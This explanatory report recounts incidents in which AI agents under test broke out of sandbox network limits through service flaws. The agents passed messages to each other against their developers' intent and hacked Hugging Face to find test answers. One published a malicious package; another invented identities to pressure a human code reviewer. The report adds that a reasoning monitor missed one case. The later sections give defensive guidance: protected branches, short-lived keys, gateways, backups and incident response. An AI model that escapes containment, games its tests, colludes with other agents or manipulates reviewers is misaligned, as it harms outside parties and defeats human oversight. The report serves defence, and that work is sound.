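OpenAI's sandboxes were virtual computers in the cloud, and many had no internet access. But the agents could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet, and they got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

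Some of the agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that they ran programs on 41 of the company's production machines. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but its tests didn't find the flaws in the software service. A program can get past a network limit by exploiting flaws in a service that the limit lets it contact.

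OpenAI also had early warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. The alert that exposed the whole affair came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

Anthropic's models got online without exploiting a flaw. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left machines that should have been sealed connected to the internet. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems.

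In four of those runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package. A public registry removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. In the sixth run, an unreleased model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

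The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that it saw nothing in the company's answers to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The earliest incident known at the time was from April. Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth case, from January, which its first search missed and it found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

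In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had believed they were in a simulation. It later called that claim too strong. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. A tester therefore can't rely on a model to notice that someone has left the network open.

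AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of its 122 test runs, which covered seven models, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

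In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI ended every run within an hour of the first alert, but the agents had been acting out of scope since 25 July, three days before the alert.

AISI kept its agents in virtual machines, and none tried to break out into its other systems. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how strong the virtual machines were. It is much better evidence that a sandbox can stay intact while the agents inside it attack people through a connection the sandbox allows.

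Other developers have had similar trouble. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that a Meta model broke into another company's systems during a security test, and that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to look up answers.

### What has happened since

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its case. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR with wider access, initially for eight weeks.

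On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. It was the first state lawsuit over these attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack on Hugging Face was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state wants a court to order safer testing and impose penalties.

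No court has tested these allegations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly reported 27 incidents, but IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean 80 attacks succeeded. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company for a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

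The complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. It says that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that nothing stopped the run automatically, so it continued for another two hours until people intervened.

### From hacking tests to ordinary use

These rates don't apply to an everyday assistant, such as one that books plumbers, because the developers had told very capable models to break into something and had removed protections that customers normally get. Each of Anthropic's runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out an attack.

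The missing safeguards seem to matter a great deal. In an OpenAI test of how often a model compromises infrastructure, the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions. Anthropic tested its safeguards on its first three incidents and found that Claude Fable 5's filters against hacking would have blocked all three, while Claude Code's automated reviewer would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from the reasoning that nothing was real.

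These checks were done afterwards, on incidents the companies already understood, so the safeguards may do worse on something new. Even with a hundredfold reduction, if one in ten unprotected runs went wrong, one in a thousand protected runs still would, and a popular product completes a thousand runs very quickly.

Some conditions behind the incidents are common outside laboratories. The manager's first-day set-up resembles AISI's, with an open internet connection and nobody watching. Another common condition is a task that can't be done. OpenAI's test had 898 problems, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems the agents discussed on their message board. AISI's instructions sometimes led an agent to believe, wrongly, that the problem couldn't be solved within the rules. An assistant told to get a plumber today, when every plumber is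 booked, faces a milder form of the same pressure. The manager can reduce it by saying what to do if nobody is free.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to tell models "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to work, the instruction still applies, whereas the false statement may lead a model to doubt that what it finds is real. But OWASP reviewed the summer's incidents and found that instructions alone can't reliably contain an agent, SC Media reports. It recommends stronger network isolation, narrow credentials and control over who can publish software.

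A business that uses no agents can still be a victim, as the security company was when it installed the harmful package. AISI advises businesses to follow ordinary security practice and be cautious about code from outside.

### Limits where the effect happens

Suppose the manager put her assistant in a flawless virtual machine and allowed it to contact only the mail service, the bank and the lock company. It could still pay the fraudster who sent the false account number. Right and wrong payments go to the same bank address, and the requests themselves are encrypted, so a network limit usually can't block only the wrong ones. Blocking the address would stop every payment, so the limit has to be set at the bank.

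Code that leaves a sandbox raises the same problem. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private project that contains planted instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. A sandbox can limit what that software can access while the agent is working. But the developer wants the agent's changes to go into the product, so the system that stores the code has to reject the bad ones.

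Programmers can do this with a *protected branch*, a version of the project that the storage system changes only under set conditions, such as passing tests and another person's approval. The agent can propose a change but can't add it to the product. In AISI's incident, the reviewer of the public project rejected the malicious code, but AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Accepting approval only from named reviewers makes it harder for an agent to get around the review by inventing identities, although it can still try to persuade a reviewer.

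The short-lived keys that OpenAI describes for delegated work also limit the damage from theft, because a thief can use a key that expires after 15 minutes for 15 minutes at most. A separate program, called a credential broker, can hold the long-lived secret and issue these keys, so the agent never sees the secret. Anthropic likewise tells its outside testers to keep keys out of the test environment.

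These measures protect better against a stolen key than against a mistaken agent. An agent that can't read the key can still send any request the broker allows, and a short expiry may not stop it in time, since the agent at PocketOS needed only nine seconds. A short-lived key therefore also has to be limited in what it permits, like a token that opens one door on one morning.

Companies with many tools can put a gateway between the agent and all of them. In the fourth of AWS's five maturity levels, the gateway refuses every call unless a written rule permits it, and checks the inputs as well as the tool's name. A rule might allow payments only to listed payees and up to $500. AWS warns that companies often check what users type but not the inputs the model writes, because they wrongly assume a model can't produce bad ones. The gateway also has to be the only route to the tools, or a script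 can bypass it.

OpenAI distinguishes controls that enforce a limit, such as a bank rejecting transfers above $500, from checks that only give advice, such as a second model flagging an odd invoice. Advisory checks are useful in ambiguous cases, but OpenAI says they should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. It adds that when a control blocks a task, people should be able to see which control it was and what would justify an exception. Otherwise, they may move the work to a system with fewer controls.

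### Delays, backups and repair

Some wrong tool calls will get past every limit, and the damage then depends on whether anyone can undo them. One of the simplest safeguards is a delay before deletion, which has to be longer than the longest period when nobody is checking. The 48-hour delay that Railway extended after the PocketOS case is long enough for something deleted on a Tuesday. But if the manager's office is closed from six on Friday until nine on Monday, nobody checks for 63 hours, and something deleted on Friday evening is gone by Sunday evening. The drawback of a delay is that it also keeps data that someone had good reason to erase, such as a former tenant's medical letter.

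A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it as well. The manager should keep at least one copy with a different provider or on a disconnected disk, and the assistant should never have the credential for it. How often she makes copies determines how much she can lose. If she makes one copy a night, an accident late in the afternoon destroys almost a day's work.

How long she keeps the copies matters just as much for errors that stay hidden. Suppose a script swaps two tenants' deposit records on 1 March and nobody notices until 10 April. If she keeps backups for 30 days, every copy she has contains the error. Keeping one copy a month for a year would solve this at little expense. It would also help to restore a few files now and then, because an untested backup may turn out to be empty or unreadable.

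Restoring everything to February would undo the correct changes made since then, so she needs to repair only the two records. A version history like the one programmers keep for code makes this much easier than a full backup does. It would also work for the assistant's notes, as long as the assistant can add versions but not remove them.

OpenAI divides the response to an accident into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Stopping comes first because an agent can make things worse while trying to help. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, warns that an agent may take further actions based on its first mistake. If the assistant has paid the wrong plumber, the manager should suspend its access to payments before anyone tries to correct the mistake, so that it can't attempt a fix by paying someone else. She can leave its web search running, since OpenAI recommends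 removing the narrowest capability that carries the risk.

OpenAI also recommends practising the response before giving an agent much freedom. A small office could write a single page listing the bank's fraud line, how to cancel the lock company's key and where the backups are, then spend an afternoon checking that it all works.

The table below shows what the manager could set up for each of her tools. Isolation helps most with the script runner, but for her riskiest tools she has to rely mainly on the bank, the mail service and the lock company.

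| Tool | Isolation | Limit at the destination | Means of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Network limits, if searches run from the office | Few, because outside sites set their own rules | None for a query already sent |
| Mailbox reader | Little effect | A short-lived, read-only credential that covers only the messages for the job | None once private data has reached someone else |
| Notes | File limits that confine the assistant to one file | Storage that keeps old versions and won't let the assistant delete them | Restore the earlier line, then look for copies of the false one |
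| Script runner | A virtual machine or container, with copies of the files and no network | Original files that only the manager can replace | Discard the copies, or restore from a separate backup |
| Message sender | Little effect | Approved recipients for attachments, an hourly limit and a short delay before sending | Cancel during the delay, and afterwards send a correction |
| Payments | Little effect | A payee list, a cap on each payment and a daily cap, all set at the bank | A card dispute, or a request to the payee or the bank |
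| Door control | Little effect | A key for one door that works for one hour | Lock the door again, though nothing reverses an entry |
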